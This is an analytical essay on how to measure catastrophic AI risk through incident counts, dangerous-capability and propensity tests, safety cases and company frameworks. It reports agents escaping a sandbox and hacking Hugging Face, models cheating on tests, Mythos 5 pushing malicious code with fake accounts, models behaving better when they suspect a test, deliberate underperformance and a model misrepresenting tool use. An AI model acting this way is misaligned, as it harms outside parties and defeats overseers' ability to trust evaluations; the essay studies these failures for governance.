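Public databases avoid some of these problems because they don't depend on developers to report. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that classifies events from news articles. According to the AI-generated explanation in one entry, OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026), the event qualifies because an article stated that the model had deleted files and whole databases without consent, so the harm was real and the AI's role in it was pivotal.

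A collection like this can show what kinds of failure occur and who suffers from them. Legislators could also use it to test a definition before they pass it, by checking which of a hundred real events a developer would have to report. SB 53's definition would probably have excluded both the deleted databases and the hack of Hugging Face, and a legislature could have noticed that kind of gap in 2025.

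But databases built from news reports can't measure how often AI systems fail. They leave out whatever journalists don't report, including nearly all near misses inside companies. Such a database could not have included the German wiki before Reuters wrote about it, or the Medicare breach before Albanese spoke. Its totals also rise when the press becomes more interested in AI. OpenAI did not name the government website from which its model took the hospital data, so a researcher merging news and company reports could easily count one breach twice or mistake two breaches for one.

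### What would make the counts usable

A usable count of incidents needs a definition that stays the same from year to year and includes near misses. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which draws on nine case studies from safety-critical industries, defines incidents as events that "did or could have caused harm". Under that definition, an escape from a sandbox counts even if staff stop it at once. The definition must also make clear what counts as one incident. The Hugging Face hack could be one incident, or 700 if each agent counts. It could also be three if each target counts, since the agents also broke into a customer's application on the cloud platform Modal and took over an OpenAI research cluster.

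Arnold and Llerena want regulators to be able to change what developers report as they learn which events matter, and to drop types of event that are already well understood. That would make the reports more useful for spotting new dangers, but without a fixed definition, counts from different years would no longer be comparable. A regulator could keep some of both benefits by leaving a small core of categories unchanged for years and adding or removing others.

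Counts also need a measure of exposure, such as the number of agent tasks or the hours that agents spend with internet access. *OpenAI Model Hacks Into HuggingFace During Cybersecurity Evaluation*, a blog post by thezvi, cites UK AI Security Institute findings that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview tried to cheat on 7.8% of the institute's tests and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 12.6%. These rates allow a comparison between models that OpenAI's list of 19 cases does not, but they apply only to the institute's tests and could change if the tests were made harder.

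An independent search for incidents would help evaluators estimate how many a developer misses. Biologists use a similar method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They mark and release one catch, then check what share of a second catch is marked. Suppose a developer finds 40 incidents in its logs and an auditor, searching separately, finds 20, ten of which are already on the developer's list. The developer found half of the auditor's incidents, so it probably found about half of all incidents, which puts the total near 80. The estimate will be too low if both searches tend to find the conspicuous incidents and miss the subtle ones.

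The auditor would need enough access to do this. METR and Redwood Research examined only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May. According to Mission Local, they also agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or the quality of its investigation. Their report covers much of what the agents did but provides little evidence about how many other incidents OpenAI had missed.

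Finally, somebody other than the developer should grade severity. OpenAI marked two of its four October cases as "critical", but a company can change its own scale. A regulator could grade each incident by how far the agent got, from only attempting something forbidden, to crossing a boundary inside the company, to entering another organisation's systems, to causing lasting damage. As with Norway's weighted offshore totals, the grades could then show that the danger had fallen even if the number of incidents had risen.

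### Were these incidents precursors of a catastrophe?

KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) reports that Wiener and two legislators behind the New York and Illinois laws called the events a "warning shot", as OpenAI had. There is a good case for treating the hack as a precursor. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and models that evade their developer's control, and the hack involved both, though it did not cause harm on the scale the definition requires. Several defences also failed. The agents escaped the sandbox twice, and OpenAI's response in early July did not keep them contained. Some agents recorded in their reasoning that the attack was probably unauthorised, but carried on. Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did.

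Arnold and Llerena nevertheless consider the hack "quite attenuated" from events that could cause mass injury or damage. The agents were looking for test answers and interfered with each other's work. OpenAI had also turned off safeguards it uses on its public models and set tasks that may have been unsolvable, so the hack is weak evidence about how released models behave. But Arnold and Llerena expect developers to keep running their most capable models internally, with fewer safeguards, before releasing them. If they are right, the conditions of the hack will recur often.

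The hack seems to me a precursor of one kind of catastrophe, a large cyberattack by agents that nobody is controlling, but nobody can say how close it came to becoming one. A calculation like those for nuclear plants would require the chance that a similar group of agents would pursue something more harmful than test answers and the chance that the next target would fail to notice, and no data exist for either.

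The incidents are more useful for judging some rules than others. If a law required developers to isolate their test models, and an outside auditor confirmed a sustained fall in escapes per million agent tasks, that would be fairly good evidence that the law had reduced this danger. The same fall would be almost no evidence about the hypothetical law on testing for biological weapons, because none of these incidents involved a person trying to make such a weapon.

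## Can tests of dangerous capability and propensity stand in for harm?

The incidents of 2026 provide almost no evidence about AI-assisted weapons, so evaluators have to produce it through tests. Volunteers, hired attackers or the models themselves attempt something close to the dangerous act under controlled conditions. These tests are good at exposing problems, but they are weaker evidence that a rule has made a catastrophe less likely, and reassuring results are often the hardest to interpret.

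### How the tests work

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something that could cause severe harm. A propensity evaluation tests whether the model tends to behave harmfully when it has the chance. *Investigating models for misalignment*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), describes propensity evaluation as a much harder scientific problem. Developers also test whether their safeguards work.

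In a novice study, researchers randomly give some untrained volunteers access to a model and let the others use only the internet. Both groups attempt a harmless task that resembles a step in making a weapon, and the difference between their success rates is the model's "uplift". Suppose that 10 of 50 volunteers succeed with the model and 5 of 50 without it. The uplift is 10 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about −4 to +24, so the result doesn't show whether the model helps. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) states that several companies released new models with extra safeguards in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices.

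Testers have a model attack a practice network, called a cyber range, and count how often it completes the whole attack. In May 2026 AISI reported that a newer version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had completed one of AISI's two ranges in 6 of 10 attempts and the other, which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10 (Shah 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). With only ten attempts, three successes are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

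Red-teamers are skilled people who test safeguards by trying to defeat them, for instance by disguising a weapons question as fiction. They may measure the share of attempts that succeed, or the hours of work before one does. If 300 independent attempts all fail, the true success rate is probably below 1% per attempt. But at a rate of 1%, an attacker who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The result also depends on who is attacking, and *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) points out that red-teamers may be less skilled or less inventive than real attackers.

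Propensity tests give a model an opportunity to misbehave and count how often it does. In one set of tests, UK AISI found that neither Mythos Preview nor Anthropic's Opus 4.7 spontaneously tried to sabotage safety research. But when sabotage was already under way, Mythos Preview continued it about twice as often as the older Opus 4.6. A propensity score can therefore depend heavily on the situation testers put the model in.

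### When a good surrogate misleads

Medical researchers call a proxy outcome a surrogate endpoint. Blood pressure, for example, can stand in for strokes. A good surrogate must predict the harm, and a treatment that improves the surrogate must also reduce the harm.

Extra heartbeats after a heart attack met the first condition, because patients who had many of them were more likely to die suddenly. Doctors therefore prescribed drugs that suppressed the extra beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), which began in the 1980s, tested whether this saved lives. Its researchers first tried the drugs on each patient and kept only those whose extra beats the drugs suppressed, about three quarters. They then randomly assigned 1,498 patients to a drug (encainide or flecainide) or a placebo.

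After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients taking one of the drugs (8.3%) had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%), according to Journal Watch. The drugs even increased deaths from irregular heartbeats, which they were meant to prevent, with 43 in the drug group and 16 in the placebo group. They had improved the surrogate in these patients but still made them more likely to die.

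Doctors discovered this only because CAST counted deaths. *Have the Findings from Clinical Risk Prediction and Trials Any Key Messages*, a review of heart drug safety, values such trials because they measure "hard endpoints rather than surrogates", but nobody can run an equivalent trial for an AI catastrophe.

*Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, a review published after CAST, argues that doctors went too far when they applied the trial's result to heart conditions it had not studied. AI evaluators could make a similar mistake if, for example, they showed that a test predicts cheating on programming tasks and then trusted it to predict help with weapons.

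### Applying both conditions to AI

With no catastrophes on record, nobody can check directly whether test scores predict them. Evaluators have to argue for the connection instead. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, set out what must be true before a failed capability test can show that a model is safe:

- The testers have thought of every important route to harm.
- The model could not do the dangerous task without being able to do the test task.
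- The testers have drawn out the model's full abilities.

Suppose a model can't plan a basic laboratory procedure. Its failure is reassuring only if every route to a weapon requires that procedure. Barnett and Thiergart think developers may be able to justify such an assumption when the concern is people misusing a model. They see no clear way to justify it for a model acting on its own, because the model might find routes that no human has considered.

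Capability scores do worse on the second condition. Developers make their models more capable regardless of the rule, and the hypothetical law on testing for biological weapons would not make the next model worse at biology. The law could only change the risk that remains after safeguards, so an evaluator has to measure that remaining risk.

Suppose a novice with only the internet has a 5% chance of completing a dangerous task. This year's model, which has no filter, raises the chance to 10%, and next year's model would raise it to 25%. The law leads the developer to add a filter to next year's model that stops 90% of novices from getting any help. The average uplift then falls from 5 percentage points to 2, even though the uplift without safeguards has risen from 5 to 20. An evaluator who looked only at capability would conclude that the danger had grown.

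The law's effect also depends on what the developer would have done without it. If the developer would have installed a weaker filter anyway, one that stops 80% of novices, uplift without the law would have been 4 points. The law then reduced uplift by 2 points, not by the full 3-point fall from 5 to 2. And if most of the novices who meet the filter switch to another company's model, the law may have almost no effect on weapons, much as the heart drugs suppressed extra beats without saving lives.

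Propensity looks more promising as an outcome because developers can change it. UK AISI found that every model in one analysis sometimes tried to cheat on hacking tests, and that more capable models did not clearly cheat more or less. It concluded that cheating depends heavily on how a developer trains a model. A rule that improved training could therefore reduce the propensity to cheat, even as capability rose. But evaluators would still have to measure that propensity accurately, and AISI's study of Claude Mythos 5 shows that this is difficult.

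### The Mythos 5 study

In July 2026, UK AISI was testing whether AI agents with internet access, which it had given them deliberately, could retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In 9 of 43 runs, Anthropic's Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that the attempt caused no real-world harm.

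Mythos 5 had described the maintainer as a simulated character. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, tested whether better information would have stopped the model. They edited the summary of earlier work that the model relied on as its memory, adding as many as 16 clarifications, such as that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They then let the model continue, with another AI system simulating the internet so that nobody could be harmed.

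The clarifications made no difference to the attack rate, and even with all 16, Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 runs. When the researchers also added a section instructing it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25. Yet when they asked it directly, with about four or more clarifications in place, it usually said that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the task. A test consisting only of questions would have made Mythos 5 look much safer than it was.

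Järviniemi and colleagues then ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking challenges, each with an opportunity to attack an uninvolved outsider. The table shows the share of runs in which each model tried to deliver malicious code and, for runs in which it did not try, the main reason found in its written reasoning.

| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not attacking |
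|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

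Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 both scored zero, but for different reasons. Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be wrong or outside its task, while GPT-5.5 mostly ran into obstacles or expected to. A more capable model with GPT-5.5's inclinations might have attacked, so a low propensity score can partly reflect a lack of ability.

### Why a falling attack rate is ambiguous

Anthropic's models released after Mythos 5 attacked far less often. Their reasoning also mentioned much more often that they might be in an alignment test, which checks whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Such mentions appeared in only 2% of Mythos 5's runs. A model may behave well only because it recognises the test, so the attack rate could fall without any improvement in how the model acts elsewhere.

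The problem can be written as a formula. Let s be the share of runs in which a model suspects an alignment test, t its attack rate in those runs, and u its attack rate in the rest:

measured attack rate = s × t + (1 − s) × u

Suppose a model never attacks when it suspects a test, so that t is zero. If it recognises 99.5% of the tests and attacks 60% of the time when it doesn't suspect one, its measured attack rate is 0.3%, the figure for Mythos 5.1. The measured rate is also 0.3% for a model that recognises 95% of the tests and attacks 6% of the time otherwise, and for a model that recognises none of them and attacks in 0.3% of all situations. In real use, where models have less reason to suspect a test, the first model could be 200 times as dangerous as the last.

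The first explanation is hard to believe on its own, because the model would have to recognise nearly every test. A mixture of better training and greater awareness seems more likely. Evaluators could look at runs where the model's reasoning shows no suspicion, but a model may suspect a test without writing it down. Järviniemi and colleagues conclude that they cannot confidently attribute the decline to better alignment. Anthropic and AISI disagree on whether training or awareness accounts for the decline, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

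Awareness can also raise the measured rate. A model that correctly identifies its surroundings as simulated may attack because nobody can get hurt. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89% of its runs that the results of its actions were fabricated, so its 32% attack rate might overstate what it would do on the real internet. But dismissing such results would be unwise, because Mythos 5 wrongly made the same kind of claim about a real person.

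Another test reverses the order of the two newest OpenAI models in the table. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, OpenAI found about half as many signs of serious misbehaviour from Astra as from GPT-5.6 Sol. In AISI's scenarios, Astra attacked more than four times as often as Sol. Both results may be correct, because ordinary programming rarely resembles a hacking challenge in which the permitted methods have failed. If a law had taken effect between the two releases, its supporters and critics could each cite a test in their favour.

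### Other ways a score can mislead

Testers may fail to draw out everything a model can do. Barnett and Thiergart list several reasons, including tools the testers did not try and models that may underperform on purpose. In AISI's study, Opus 4.8 reasoned at such length that it ran out of working memory in 153 of its 200 runs, and Järviniemi and colleagues think its attack rate of 8% might have been higher in longer tests. If a law rewards low capability scores, a developer has little reason to make the extra effort that would raise them.

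Tests can also become so easy that they no longer distinguish one model from the next. By May 2026, a model had completed each of AISI's two ranges in some attempts. A regulator can still conclude from a full score that a model needs strong safeguards, but can no longer use the test to measure how quickly the danger is growing.

The third threat is that making release legally depend on one particular test gives developers a strong incentive to train models and tune filters until they pass it, which they can do without cheating. For instance, OpenAI checks that GPT-6 Astra resists jailbreaks (tricks for getting past a model's safeguards) found in earlier testing. Any responsible developer would do the same, but the score then partly measures how thoroughly staff have fixed known problems. OpenAI also runs new rounds of automated attacks, which are a better guide to tricks that nobody has found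 yet.

In a hypothetical case, a filter blocks 60 of the 100 bypasses in an official test before a law takes effect, and 60 of 100 comparable bypasses that the developer has never seen. A year later, it blocks 98 of the official bypasses and 70 of 100 new, equally difficult ones. The official score has risen by 38 points but protection against new bypasses by only 10, so a regulator who saw only the official score would overstate the improvement almost fourfold.

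### How much can better testing fix?

The fresh set in that example is a held-out test, which the developer has not seen. Such a test works well against training towards a known test, but it doesn't stay held out for long. A developer that runs the model on its own computers can usually record the questions, so testers need new questions of roughly the same difficulty each time. Held-out questions also do little about test awareness, since a model can recognise an unfamiliar test as a test.

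Independent testers have less reason to prefer an easy test, but they need considerable access. AISI ran the models with their hacking filters turned off and could read their full reasoning. Without the reasoning, it could not have measured how often the models suspected they were being tested. AISI and Anthropic also discussed their findings, and AISI is sharing its records with METR for a separate review.

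The best check on a test is to compare its predictions with what models do after release. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) did this at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took real ChatGPT conversations with an older model, removed its last answer and had the new, unreleased model answer instead. Automated graders counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour in the new answers, such as lying about tool use. After the release, the researchers applied the same graders to the new model's real conversations. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations in total.

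When a category of misbehaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less common, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of change 92% of the time. A standard test of difficult prompts that had caused trouble before was right 54% of the time on the same categories, barely better than chance. OpenAI has used that test in launch decisions. The comparison suggests that some established safety tests would be poor surrogates even for common misbehaviour, let alone catastrophes.

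Simulated conversations also reduce the problem of models recognising that they are being tested. In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), GPT-5.2 labelled 5.1% of simulated conversations as tests, close to the 5.4% of real conversations it mislabelled. The model identified standard tests made mostly of artificial examples nearly every time. Outsiders can use a less accurate version of the method. With 100,000 publicly available conversations in place of OpenAI's private data, the average prediction was off by a factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for recent private data.

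The method has serious limits. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was no more accurate overall than assuming that each kind of misbehaviour would stay as common as before. Its worst error was on "calculator hacking", in which a model uses a web browser as a calculator and presents this as a search. It predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, but the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

For catastrophic risk, rarity is a bigger obstacle. OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. On a service that handles 100 million messages a day, behaviour that occurs at that rate would happen 500 times a day. Help with a biological weapon could be far rarer than that and do much more harm. Real use is also an imperfect standard for checking test results, because somebody has to notice the misbehaviour. Järviniemi and colleagues cite Anthropic's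 finding that its monitor would probably have missed what Mythos 5 did in a separate incident, because the model's reasoning made its actions seem justified.

### Which results could count for or against a rule?

The strongest evidence about a rule on misuse would come from having independent attackers use new methods to test the safeguards on the publicly available model. These tests measure the risk that remains after safeguards, which a rule can change. Test awareness is also less likely to distort the results, at least when the safeguard is a separate filter that treats a tester's question the same as a criminal's. If the share of skilled attackers who get through falls from 40% to 10%, an evaluator can reasonably say that the model has become harder to misuse. To credit the rule, the evaluator must also show that the developer would not have made the same improvement without it.

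Deployment simulation, combined with a count of incidents after release, can support claims about common misbehaviour, such as that models deceive their users less often than before, but not claims about rare, severe misuse. Capability tests are better for deciding which models people need protection from than for judging whether a rule provided that protection. If a model clearly fails a task after testers have tried hard to draw out its abilities, that is decent evidence that it can't yet help much with the task, so the rule may have had little danger to reduce.

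A bad propensity result is stronger evidence than a good one. An attack rate of 60%, like Mythos 5's, is strong evidence of a problem, and a regulator could reasonably demand a fix before release. A rate near zero is much weaker evidence of safety unless the testers can show that the model was able to attack and did not recognise the test. Lawmakers should be cautious about citing a near-zero rate as proof that their law works.

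Even the best of these measures covers only one step on the way to a catastrophe. If the share of attacks that get past a filter falls by three quarters, the risk of an epidemic may fall by much less.

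## What does an AI safety case or developer framework prove about risk?

Developers use test results and descriptions of their safeguards to argue in writing that a model is safe enough to use. A sound argument is evidence about one model. Neither a sound argument nor a poor one shows whether a law requiring such arguments makes models safer.

The accuracy of a safety case doesn't show how much the requirement to write one reduced risk. A developer whose model poses very little risk might write an excellent case because the law requires it, but change nothing about the model or its safeguards. The requirement then hasn't reduced risk at all. At another developer, staff preparing a case might discover that the filter that blocks weapons questions doesn't cover one group of users. They extend the filter, which cuts the risk from 4 units to 1, and then write a careless case that estimates the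 risk at 0.1. Their case understates the remaining risk by a factor of ten, but the requirement has removed three quarters of the original risk.

Wilkinson reports that inspectors of hazardous plants have seen some well-run sites submit poor safety cases, and some poor sites submit cases that made conditions look better than they were. In Wilkinson's experience, the main benefit comes from preparing the case and the improvements this leads to, not from the finished document.

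### Anthropic's case for Claude Opus 4.6

A safety case contains a claim about the system, evidence, an argument connecting the evidence to the claim, and answers to the known objections. Anthropic's February 2026 *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 has much the same structure. It is a useful example because METR read an unredacted version and published its objections.

Sabotage here means actions a model takes on its own that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic's main claim is that this risk is "very low but not negligible". To support it, the company considers eight pathways, including planting flaws in code to help future misaligned models, corrupting the data used to train them, escaping to outside computers, and undermining decisions in a major government. If each pathway contributes little risk, the total is low.

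Four broader claims support the argument on every pathway. The table gives one objection to each, taken from METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026). "Hidden goals" means dangerous aims that a model pursues consistently and its developer did not intend.

| Anthropic's claim | Main support | An objection from METR | METR's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models trained this way are relatively unlikely to have hidden goals | Similarity to Opus 4.5, and training that does not significantly reward such goals | The changes since Opus 4.5 may be too large for its behaviour to offer strong assurance | Agrees |
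| Anthropic's assessment found no evidence of hidden goals | Simulated scenarios, study of the model's internals, monitoring and outside tests | Anthropic did not specify how much misbehaviour would count against the claim | Agrees |
| Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be able to conceal such goals from the assessment | Test scenarios that are generated afresh for each run | The model can probably recognise artificial scenarios | Uncertain |
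| Limits on its covert reasoning and long-term planning make ambitious harm very difficult | A staff survey and some tests of ability | The tests did not draw out its full ability to reason covertly | Agrees, with significant reservations |

The claim about concealment matters most, because finding no hidden goals is reassuring only if the model could not have concealed them. METR was not convinced of that. It had also seen Opus 4.6 cheat in more than 10% of runs on one set of long programming tasks, and it suspected that Anthropic's assessment had missed other misbehaviour.

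METR nevertheless agreed that the overall risk was very low, but said it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident or a dramatic new display of ability. Those weeks are decent evidence about the model's abilities, since users would probably have noticed and publicised a striking new skill. They are much weaker evidence about rare sabotage, for the same reasons that years without a catastrophe are weak evidence about the risk of one. Anthropic also could not have had this evidence when it decided to release the model.

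### A survey of 16 people

Anthropic also published a broader Risk Report in February 2026. In one section, Anthropic argues that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating scientific research. The main evidence was a survey that asked 16 employees whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. Anthropic reported that none of them believed it could.

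METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) describes how Anthropic arrived at that result. Five employees at first gave less reassuring answers, and Anthropic contacted them to clarify. Four then changed their answers, and one never answered the question directly. The most reassuring answer available was "unlikely", which the survey defined as a chance below 50%. The published result would have been the same if all 15 people who gave that answer had put the chance at 40%.

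METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but found that the evidence in Anthropic's document did not establish it. METR based its agreement instead on its own tests and on the lack of credible reports, after months of public use, that the model had automated any dangerous field of research.

### How doubt adds up

When an argument has several steps that must all be right, small doubts accumulate. If five steps each have an independent 95% chance of being right, the chance that all five are right is 0.95^5, or about 77%. To be 99% confident in the whole argument, a developer would need to be about 99.8% confident in each step.

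The remaining 23% is the chance that the argument fails, not the chance of a catastrophe, because a model can be safe even if the case for its safety is wrong. Suppose the yearly risk is 1 in 10,000 if the argument holds and 1 in 100 if it doesn't. The overall risk is then:

0.77 × 0.0001 + 0.23 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0024

That is roughly 1 in 420, or 24 times the figure the argument supports. Nearly all of the risk comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong. Finding a broken step in the argument therefore does more for safety than refining the final estimate from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 12,000.

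The steps are unlikely to be independent, because the same staff often write them using the same evidence. METR thought that Anthropic's arguments on three of the eight pathways were weaker because all three relied on the alignment assessment. If Opus 4.6 could tell it was being tested, all three would weaken together. Similarly, thezvi (2026) notes in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the company's next report in August, that Anthropic concedes many of its other claims fail if it is wrong that its models lack strong covert abilities.

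This dependence matters far less for steps that must all hold than for safeguards that back each other up. If five steps each have a 95% chance of being right, the chance that all five are right is between 75% and 95%, however they are related. But two monitors that each miss 5% of attacks will together miss only 0.25% if their failures are independent, and 5% if they miss the same attacks. METR raised this concern about Anthropic's monitoring, which partly uses AI. A prompt that makes one copy of Claude misbehave might also work on the copy monitoring it.

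### Criticisms from older industries

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argued in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that people who set out to show that a system is safe will tend to look for evidence that it is. She wanted engineers to look instead for ways it could be unsafe. Anthropic's survey illustrates her concern. Anthropic told employees at the start that the survey was a main input to "ruling out or in" a higher safety level, and it put the key question under a heading about abilities that "we don't expect to see". It followed up only with employees whose answers implied more risk. METR saw no sign that Anthropic had pressured them strongly, but it had read only summaries of those conversations.

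A safety case can also miss a serious danger if the people producing it treat it as paperwork. On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in mid-air, probably because escaped fuel ignited on a hot pipe. All 14 people on board died. BAE Systems had recently produced a safety case for the Nimrod fleet that should have identified this danger. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that the people involved had treated the case as a documentary exercise because they assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of service was safe. BAE had left more than 40% of the hazards "open" and more than 30% "unclassified".

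Length makes this worse. Wilkinson writes that the safety cases for some older nuclear plants ran to thousands of documents, and that early offshore cases were more useful to the regulator than to the operator's own staff. Anthropic's August report is short by comparison, but its 186 pages are still a lot for a busy engineer to read. Operators have dealt with the problem by writing good summaries, and Haddon-Cave recommended shorter cases that the people running a system could understand.

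Critics also object that companies model their own risk and can choose favourable assumptions. The best reply to this and the other criticisms is a sceptical, competent reviewer, like the regulator Wilkinson considers essential. Such a reviewer can ask for evidence the writer did not look for, notice unresolved hazards, and rerun a model with less favourable assumptions.

Independent review is not enough on its own. The Nimrod safety case had an outside adviser, the defence company QinetiQ, but Haddon-Cave found that QinetiQ had endorsed BAE's work without properly reading it. METR clearly read Anthropic's reports, and sent more than two dozen questions about the one on sabotage. But METR had no power to delay the model, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication of either review. Anthropic did not use the veto, though METR reworded one minor point about Opus 4.6's training.

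METR has also yet to reject a report's main conclusion. It calls an issue "critical" if the issue is serious enough to make it significantly disagree with that conclusion, and it found no critical issues in either review. The speaker in *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, a talk about Anthropic's 2025 pilot report, says that METR disputed some details of that report too but agreed that the risk was very low. METR may have been right each time, but an evaluator would learn more about how demanding the reviews are from a case that failed.

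### The hazard that was missing from the report

Reviewers can check every step in a document and still miss a danger that its writers left out. METR did not review the sections on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's February Risk Report, and those sections had a serious gap.

The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports Anthropic's August disclosure that its filters for biological weapons questions were off from May 2025 to April 2026 on the platforms where contractors chat with its models to help train them. About 50,000 people had access to these platforms. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off logging, so the people who review misuse never saw the chats.

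Anthropic later used another model to search the transcripts. It flagged 1,197 as high risk, all but 62 of them from Anthropic's own teams or from people hired to test the safeguards. Staff read those 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. But the February report had not considered these platforms, and Anthropic has raised its rating of the risk its models posed at that time from "very low" to "low". It also now thinks other, similar problems are more likely to exist.

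A five-step argument therefore also depends on a sixth step, that the list of hazards is complete. This step may well be the weakest, and reviewers can test it only if they can examine evidence from outside the document.

### Frameworks that companies can rewrite

A safety case usually concerns one model or a small group of models, while a framework covers all of a company's frontier models. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the twelve frameworks that companies had published by December 2025:

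| Element | Frameworks that include it |
|---|---|
| Safeguards for released models | 12 |
| Some form of internal or external oversight | 12 |
| A process for updating the framework | 12 |
| Protection of model weights against theft | 11 |
| Thresholds for dangerous capabilities | 9 |
| Conditions for halting release | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Tests designed to draw out a model's full abilities | 7 |

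All twelve companies planned for changes to their frameworks, but four set no conditions under which they would stop developing a model. This matters more now that the European Code and the laws of California and New York all build on these frameworks (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*). A company that rewrites its framework therefore also changes its duties under California's SB 53.

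Anthropic made such a change in May 2026 to its Responsible Scaling Policy, revising the threshold for models that could help create new kinds of chemical or biological weapons. According to The Next Web, the threshold previously covered models that could "significantly help" threat actors. In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), it covers models that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. To meet this threshold, a model would have to let a well-funded team do work that otherwise requires one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists.

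In August, Anthropic reported that its models may give significant help to relevant threat actors but do not meet the threshold it revised in May. It would have been hard to report the same finding and still place the models below the old threshold. Anthropic said it made the change to follow the threat of concern more closely, and the old wording may have been too broad. But an evaluator who recorded only "below threshold" before and after May would miss that the threshold had changed.

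thezvi expects AI companies to adjust a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and to act if a model is obviously dangerous without crossing it. If that is correct, a framework is a guide to the company's judgement more than a limit on it. thezvi accepts that companies should sometimes relax their rules, but thinks they should need much better reasons when a release is pending.

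Even a sensible revision to a framework can hide conduct that would have breached the earlier version. Anthropic (2026) disclosed on its policy page that in 2024 it finished a round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline. It then extended the interval to six months so that staff would not rush the tests. A developer that tests every five months would comply with the new rule, though it would have missed every deadline under the old one.

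Economists measure output at constant prices so that they can compare years in which prices differ. Evaluators could similarly keep an old version of a framework and score each year's conduct against both that version and the current one. They would have several versions to choose from at Anthropic, which issued five between 24 February and 8 July 2026.

### Assessors inside the companies

Outside evaluators' access to AI developers' models improved considerably during 2026. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR study their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic can require narrow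 redactions in their reports but no longer has the veto it held in the spring. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay. A delayed report loses much of its value if the developer has already replaced the model.

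Assessors with this kind of access are much more likely to find a forgotten contractor platform than people who only read a report, if their scope covers it. Unlike bank examiners, who work for a regulator with legal powers, these assessors are there by agreement with the company. METR also now works inside both developers, so anything it tends to overlook could go unnoticed at both.

### What an evaluator could check

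An evaluator can count the defects that reviewers find in a safety case, much as the offshore regulator recorded its objections in issue notes. But a short list could mean either that the case is good or that the reviewer is weak. Testing reviewers on cases with deliberately planted flaws would help show which.

Recording what a review changed is more useful. After Anthropic revised its sabotage report in March, METR withdrew two significant objections and six minor ones. Those objections concerned the report's reasoning and evidence, so withdrawing them shows that the report improved but doesn't show that the model became safer. METR also recommended that Anthropic monitor close to 100% of its internal sessions with Claude Code, a programming tool, up from 10%. If Anthropic did this because of the review, the review would have strengthened a safeguard. Even then, SB 53 would not deserve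 the credit, because Anthropic wrote the report to keep a promise it had made when it launched an earlier model.

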